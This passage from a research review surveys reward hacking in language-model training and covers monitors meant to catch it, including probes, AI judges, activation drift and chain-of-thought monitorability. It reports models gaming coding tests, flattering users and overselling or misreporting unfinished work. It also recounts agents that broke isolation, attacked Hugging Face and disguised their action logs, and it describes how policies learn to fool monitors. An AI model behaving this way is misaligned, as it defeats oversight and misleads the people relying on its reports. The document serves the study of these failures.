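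Penalties from either monitor now failed to prevent gaming in most runs, even though the judge had classified 86% of responses correctly in tests before training and the probe 76%. Models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than before training, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer than before.

Simulated monitors that were right only 70% of the time did as well or better. Their errors were random, so the policy had no consistent bias to exploit. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will remain during training.

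In the runs with the judge, the policy learned to present the exploit in ways that the judge often accepted. In the three runs where the researchers checked, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 points. Three other judges, which were not used in training, lost 30 to 34 points on the same responses. A second language model is therefore a less independent check than it seems. More capable judges held up better, although all the judges had performed similarly before training. With GLM 5.1 as the judge, the final models solved 19.4% of the problems.

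Even the perfect monitor failed in four of ten runs when the researchers used it only for screening. It flagged programs that replaced the tests and failed the real ones, but not correct programs that also replaced the tests. Training rewarded these correct programs, and replacing the tests became more common. An internal reading wouldn't solve this problem if the developer defined gaming in the same way.

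Easier problems reduced gaming without any monitor. On the standard problems, of which the model could initially solve 20%, gaming took over in every unmonitored run. On an easier set, of which it could solve 49%, gaming took over in 60% of runs. Easier problems should also make a monitor's job easier. If the 90% accurate monitor wrongly flags a tenth of honest attempts, such an attempt earns

0.5 + 3s − 0.3

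on average, where s is the share of problems the model solves. An exploit earns 0.8, so honest attempts pay better once s exceeds 20%.

### First the text, then the activations

Goodfire's experiment left open whether a policy would change its text or its representations if either could raise the reward. Wong and colleagues ran their probe on the policy's own activations, so both were possible. To measure changes in the representations, they ran the same response y through the trained policy and the original model and compared the probe's outputs:

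drift = probe( h_policy(x, y) ) − probe( h_base(x, y) )

A negative value means that the probe scores the policy's activations lower than the original model's on the same text. The policy first learned to write exploits that the probe would have missed in the original model too. Drift came later, when gaming was already common, and averaged −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The policy received the probe's output only as an ordinary reward, with no gradient through the probe. Nanda had considered this arrangement less worrying, but here it still changed the representations.

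The penalty itself seems to cause the drift. Drift could also occur without the policy learning to fool the probe, if a model that earns rewards for replacing tests stops representing this as deceptive and a deception probe then gives lower scores. Two results count against this explanation. With screening, gaming still took over in some runs, but the activations didn't drift. In one run with a very sensitive probe, there was no gaming, yet drift increased until the probe's many false alarms had almost disappeared.

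The decline was largest at layer 22, which the probe read, and smaller at layer 18. Probes at layers 9, 27 and 35 showed no decline. This gives some support for using one internal tool for training and another for checks, although all these probes were trained on the same examples.

A probe trained on the exploit itself worked much better. The researchers collected responses from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them, and repeated the same runs with the probe as a penalty. Gaming never took over and the activations didn't drift. The probe also suppressed gaming in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems, but the drift in those runs averaged −0.32. A developer who looked only at behaviour would have missed this damage to the probe.

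Stronger penalties suppressed gaming better but caused more drift. At the highest setting, where the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the usual weight, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers that kept the probe's score low.

### Medical advice and biographies

Wong and colleagues also compared probes and judges on two tasks with other loopholes. In the first, a model answers patients' questions. It earns 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the second, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of facts, which encourages the model to invent them.

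Simple penalties had little or no effect in most cases. The researchers then made the monitors flag more responses, replaced some hard examples with easier ones, used more capable judges, and used the probes for screening instead of penalties. The table shows by how many percentage points these improved versions reduced the rate of gaming.

| Task | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 22.4 | 23.2 |
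| Biographies | 9 | 86.2 |

On medical advice, both methods reduced sycophancy to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe did this even though it had flagged almost half of the innocent answers in a test before training.

On biographies, the judge worked clearly better than the probe. Wikipedia supported only 11% of the model's claims after training without a monitor, 11% with the probe and 32% with the judge, compared with 49% after training without the loophole. The probe had been trained on a different collection of hallucinations and caught only about 30% of the gaming that emerged as the model trained. Prasad and colleagues' more successful probes were trained on their own model's answers, so this probe may have failed more because of its training data than because it used activations.

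An earlier conference abstract of the study reports that the improved monitors cut gaming to 0%, but in the later text Wong and colleagues conclude that no method removed all gaming without some loss of performance.

### Penalising a general idea of shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tried to correct the reward without any examples of the exploit. They used the same coding loophole with two other small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations, in which one sentence describes a shortcut, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem, and the other describes fixing the problem properly. The average difference between the activations for the two kinds of sentence gives a "shortcut" direction d.

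A response with hidden state h gets the score s = h · d. The method then compares this score with those of other responses to the same problem:

z = ( s − average s ) / max( spread of s, 0.1 )

In the more successful of two versions, a response with a positive z has its reward r changed to

r′ = r · ( 1 − α · σ(z) )

where σ converts z to a number between 0 and 1. Other rewards stay the same. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from r′ and divides by its spread. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely the response becomes.

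At Wu and Tang's setting of α = 2, every response with an above-average shortcut score gets a negative reward, because σ(z) is above one half for any positive z. This is much harsher than the discount they describe. An exploit worth 3.5 points with z = 1 drops to −1.6, well below the 0.5 points for an honest failure. At α = 1 it would still be worth 0.9, so training would reinforce it over an honest failure. This probably explains why gaming on Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

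The table shows the rate of gaming when the loophole was open and the share of problems solved when it was closed, in percent.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: gaming | Solved | Llama 3.2 3B: gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole, no correction | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortcut direction removed while the model writes | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Points subtracted for a high shortcut score | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
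| Reward multiplied as above | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No loophole, no correction | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

These are large gains for a direction derived from sentences unrelated to code. But Wu and Tang didn't compare it with a judge or a trained probe, and they didn't report variation between runs for these results. They found that the shortcut direction hardly changed during reinforcement learning, but they checked this only in models trained without the penalty, where nothing in the training favored changing it.

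The paper's description also seems to contain an error. It has the reading taken at the last token of the prompt, where the hidden state is the same for every response to that prompt. Every z would then be zero and the method would have no effect, so the reading is presumably taken from the response.

### Changing the activations during training

Two methods from 2025 act on the activations directly while a model learns from flawed data. Runjin Chen and colleagues' preventative steering uses a persona vector v, a direction that represents a trait such as sycophancy. During training, the developer adds it to the activations:

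h ← h + c · v

where c sets the strength. The added vector already supplies the trait, so the flawed examples put less pressure on the weights to learn it. After training, the developer takes the vector away.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, from Helena Casademunt and colleagues, does the opposite. It removes whatever part of the activations lies along the direction u of an unwanted concept, where u has length 1:

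h ← h − ( h · u ) u

The model then has to fit the data without using that concept. Neither method gives the model a score to maximise, but both depend on finding the right direction. *Steering RL Training* describes them as promising for supervised fine-tuning and notes that researchers have done less work on such methods in reinforcement learning.

The method in Wu and Tang's second row resembles concept ablation because it also removes a direction, but only while the model generates text, not during weight updates. They attribute its weaker results to this difference, since the model can learn to work around the missing direction.

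Inoculation prompting applies the idea behind preventative steering to text. The developer asks for the exploit in the training prompt and removes that request afterwards. In *Steering RL Training*, models from some runs rarely gamed the tests once the request was gone, while models from other runs did so almost every time.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports more consistent success with a matched target. The method adds a KL penalty that keeps the policy's output probabilities on the prompt's tokens close to those of a reference model. The penalty does not apply to the response. On three tasks, gaming stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% after ordinary training, and accuracy was as good or better. Because the signal comes from output probabilities rather than activations, the result is stronger evidence for matching the target than for using a signal closer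 to the model.

### When a simple check is enough

Internal readings should be compared with ordinary checks of the output as well as with AI judges. In an experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B on synthetic arithmetic, a bug made the grader accept one particular wrong answer, which also appeared in the prompt as a hint. The model learned to copy the hint. A probe separated copied answers from honest ones almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the hint caught every case. In a version where the grader also required several lines of working, an exploit would have been harder to spot, but the model never learned one. These were single runs on a very small model, so larger models may behave differently.

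The LeetCode exploit is also easy to find in the text, because a program can search each response for a function with the same name as the tests. The task is useful for studying how monitors fail, but it doesn't show that activations can reveal gaming that isn't visible in the text.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) studied less obvious gaming in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples, and used activations to detect gaming as the models wrote. On mixtures not used to train the detector, its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But they treated those verdicts as correct, so any gaming that the detector found and GPT-4o missed would count as the detector's error.

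## What deployed systems and developers' reports show

In the coding experiments, researchers planted a known loophole and compared runs that differed mainly in the monitor, so they could tell what had changed the model's behaviour. A company that trains a commercial model, however, changes many things between versions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates ChatGPT by fine-tuning a model on good responses, written by people or by existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. These signals cover such things as an answer's correctness, its safety and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't give their relative weights, which shape the result.

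Observers can therefore seldom trace a bad habit in such a model to one signal. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wants independent researchers to investigate whether misbehaviour stems from particular reinforcement learning runs. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Without such an investigation, observations of deployed systems can suggest causes but can't establish them.

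### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI published its account because an update to GPT-4o had made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, and it also changed memory and the freshness of the data. OpenAI's early assessment is that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

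OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before it combines them, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. A small calculation shows how that can mislead. Suppose the policy chooses between a candid reply and a flattering one, and the reference model gives them equal probability. If Δ is the flattering reply's total reward minus the candid one's, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of weight β flatters with probability

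1 / ( 1 + exp( −Δ/β ) )

With β = 0.1 and an invented starting value of Δ = −0.25, the policy flatters 8% of the time. If three changes to the training each raise Δ by 0.15, any one alone brings flattery to 27%, which a tester might overlook, and all three together bring it to 88%.

The trial with real users was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new signal. OpenAI compared versions by users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers and their patterns of use, and the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks and released the update because users had reacted well.

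The episode is evidence that a policy can game approval of its finished answers, as it did in the controlled experiments with AI judges. Because the approval came from people, it isn't evidence about AI feedback in particular. OpenAI doesn't say whether an AI judge supplied part of the primary signal, but if one did, it was part of the signal that had been restraining the flattery.

### One kind of misbehaviour for each signal?

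GPT-4o is one of the examples in a classification that Steven Byrnes proposed in 2026. He argues that each kind of training signal leaves its own recognisable kind of misbehaviour:

| Training signal | Expected misbehaviour | Byrnes's example |
|---|---|---|
| Text to imitate | any human vice found in the text, such as jealousy or spite | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, known as Sydney |
| Human approval | flattery | GPT-4o |
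| Automatic verifier, such as a program's tests | ruthless pursuit of a passing result, whatever the developer intended | OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face |
| AI judge | trickery where the judge is easy to fool | models that oversell their work |

The last three signals all come from the finished output, so they are about equally far from the model. If Byrnes is right, a developer can infer little from distance about which misbehaviour to expect, and the kind of evaluator matters more. He doesn't use language models heavily and relies on other people's reports of them.

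Byrnes's general rule is that putting more weight on a training signal produces more of the misbehaviour typical of that signal. He expects a model trained against an AI judge to behave well where the judge is competent, and to use trickery on tasks hard enough to confuse the judge. He doesn't expect it to follow its instructions with extreme literalness, because a language model that reads the instructions can roughly follow their intent. He also expects a model trained with both verifiers and judges to infer from context which is likely to be grading, and to misbehave accordingly. This last prediction has the weakest support, because he wrote his proposal in response to another writer's report of behaviour like that, so the report can't also count as a test of it.

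In the comments, one reader argued that only imitation is really different, because it has no evaluator to fool, and that the other three are Goodhart's law applied to three measures. Another asked why Byrnes separates human approval from AI approval, since human labelers often grade long transcripts against a rubric, as AI judges do, and an AI judge can play an ordinary user. Byrnes conceded the overlap, but he thinks what earns approval from a person isn't quite the same as what earns it from a language model.

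Distillation is a bigger problem for the scheme. When a commenter asked how it fits in, Byrnes replied that if a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another model that learned to satisfy verifiers, the student may pick up the ruthlessness, even though mathematically it has only imitated text. So one can't predict which misbehaviour to expect from the loss function used in the last stage of training without also knowing where the target text came from and, if a model wrote it, how that model was trained.

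The most useful objection concerns tasks where a verifier and a judge grade the same answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that each wrongly accepts a fifth of bad answers and that their mistakes are independent. Both would accept only 4% of bad answers, but training would then reinforce those answers, which pass the tests and also look defensible to a reader. The commenter proposed a way to decide between the two accounts. If models on doubly graded tasks sometimes exploit the tests and sometimes persuade the judge, Byrnes's account of switching fits better. If their failures mostly satisfy both graders and still miss the goal, training against both has selected for a kind of misbehaviour that isn't in his table.

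The explanation in the first row is also incomplete. Imitation of human text may explain why Sydney could be jealous and spiteful at all, but, as one reader pointed out, it doesn't explain why Sydney was so much worse than other chatbots of the time.

### Work that looks better than it is

Byrnes's example for AI judges is *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt had worked mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long projects where agents ran without supervision. He found that on large, hard-to-check tasks, the models skipped the trickier parts, played down problems and claimed to have finished.

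In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could run several operations at once and stop them partway. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model described this as keeping the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. Models usually admitted such things when he asked directly, and he hasn't seen Anthropic's models tell a plain, clearly intentional lie.

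A second copy of the model, asked to review the work critically, assessed it reasonably well in simple cases. In harder cases, the reviewer often believed the worker's write-up, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. The ratings also seemed to become less reliable when the agents had already used periodic AI reviews to steer the project. Although nobody was training the model at that point, using a reviewer's verdicts to choose the next steps may have been enough to select work that also impressed a somewhat different reviewer, much as best-of-n sampling exploits a reward model without changing any weights.

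Greenblatt guesses that the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. If a grader notices a failed attempt more readily than a missing one, a model earns a higher reward by silently skipping the difficult part. This would fit Byrnes's prediction about judges well, but other explanations fit some of the same facts. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it ran out of room for text, which could come from a length penalty or from training runs that failed when they hit the limit. In other cases the model may have lacked the ability. Greenblatt isn't sure how much of the behaviour would remain if a developer fixed the grading.

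Comparing companies could help if anyone knew what each one trained on. Some people told Greenblatt that OpenAI's coding models oversell their work less, but are also less competent when the task is loosely specified. He suspects that Anthropic trains relatively more on hard-to-grade tasks. The classification needs differences of this kind, but the only evidence for this one so far is secondhand reports and Greenblatt's guess.

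His use of the models is also unusual, as he acknowledges, and ordinary programming with a person watching probably shows much less of this. Still, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" commented on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that he objected to the post's mood, not to its particular claims.

Greenblatt sees about a 70% chance that these problems shrink greatly within a year, and about a 45% chance that they virtually disappear. He thinks similar misbehaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and where checking an answer may be little easier than producing it. The best theoretical argument for using a judge is that judging is easier than doing, and that argument doesn't hold on such tasks.

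### Agents that studied their scorer

The example for verifiers comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of computer security tasks. In each task, an agent has to use one specified vulnerability in a program to obtain a secret string. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conclude that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

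ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, so many of the agents had no honest way to pass. They behaved as if their training had rewarded passing results, since an agent rewarded only for real solutions would have had no reason to investigate the scorer in that situation.

But this case doesn't match a pure verifier, because the agents wrongly believed that a language model would also read the record of their actions and disqualify any flag obtained by other means. They soon found a general way to produce flags, then put much of their effort into making the record look legitimate. They were trying to satisfy both a check on the result and a judge of the process. This fits the objection about doubly graded tasks better than it fits Byrnes's table.

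The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and OpenAI removed some of the context about the model's training from the published report. One researcher mentioned that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain part of what happened. The investigators used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and they expect it made errors they didn't catch. About 5% of the agents had themselves run on Sol.

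A later post from Redwood Research suggests that the four kinds of misbehaviour may share one cause. In *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs*, Alex Mallen, Aghyad Deeb and Greenblatt (2026) find that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to game their tasks because doing so increases their score. A model with that general tendency would flatter users, exploit tests or mislead a judge, depending on which signal determined its score. Claude 3.5 Haiku generalised in a similar way after researchers deliberately trained it to exploit 47 flaws of reward models.

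### What OpenAI keeps out of the reward

The agents in the Hugging Face incident looked for ways to change the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the agents didn't seem interested in changing their written reasoning, even though a scorer with access to the full transcript could have read that too. This may be because the reasoning had never affected their rewards. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not see a model's reasoning during reinforcement learning. The policy is meant to keep the reasoning informative for monitors, because penalties on written reasoning had already taught a model to leave its cheating out of what it wrote.

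OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that a developer should have to document its safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, Bu Shuqing's summary for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, OpenAI's measures include tuning the graders and using agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could game. After a serious incident, researchers are to look for the cause by removing parts of the training or resampling the model's responses, and OpenAI is to publish the conclusions. Publication would give outsiders evidence about individual signals that they now lack.

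Keeping graders away from a model's reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. It found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time didn't appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the release of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

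OpenAI doesn't name any training signal as the cause. It changed much of Astra's training, from the composition of the early training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. The network's design may also have changed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which runs data through the same layers repeatedly and can do more of its computation without producing text. The safety experts who told Fortune they were alarmed mostly feared that other companies would take the technique further. They didn't claim that it necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor.

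Reinforcement learning can also change reasoning that no grader reads, because it reinforces whatever reasoning tends to precede highly rewarded answers. Nobody has shown that this happened with Astra.

Lower monitorability also makes an encouraging result in the same announcement harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor flagged 80 of them, 40 flags for Astra could mean that it misbehaved in 50 tasks and was detected at the same rate, or in 100 tasks and was detected at half the rate. The actual detection rates depend on how much the monitor relied on the model's reasoning, and only the number of flags is public.

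OpenAI also reads its models' activations, but it describes this as monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers inspect the activations at every token a model generates and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough systems. The monitoring as a whole adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. The same document describes improving reward models to better detect unsafe behaviour, but doesn't mention using the activation classifiers as a reward. On that description, OpenAI has kept the independent check that critics of training on internal signals want to protect.

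Developers can still put some pressure on the classifiers by acting on their alarms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, that need more time to meet its safety standards. If staff keep changing the training until the alarms stop, they select for models that don't trigger the classifiers, whether or not those models behave better. A few such decisions per model exert far less pressure than a reward applied at every update, but the pressure grows each time a developer repairs a model and tries again.
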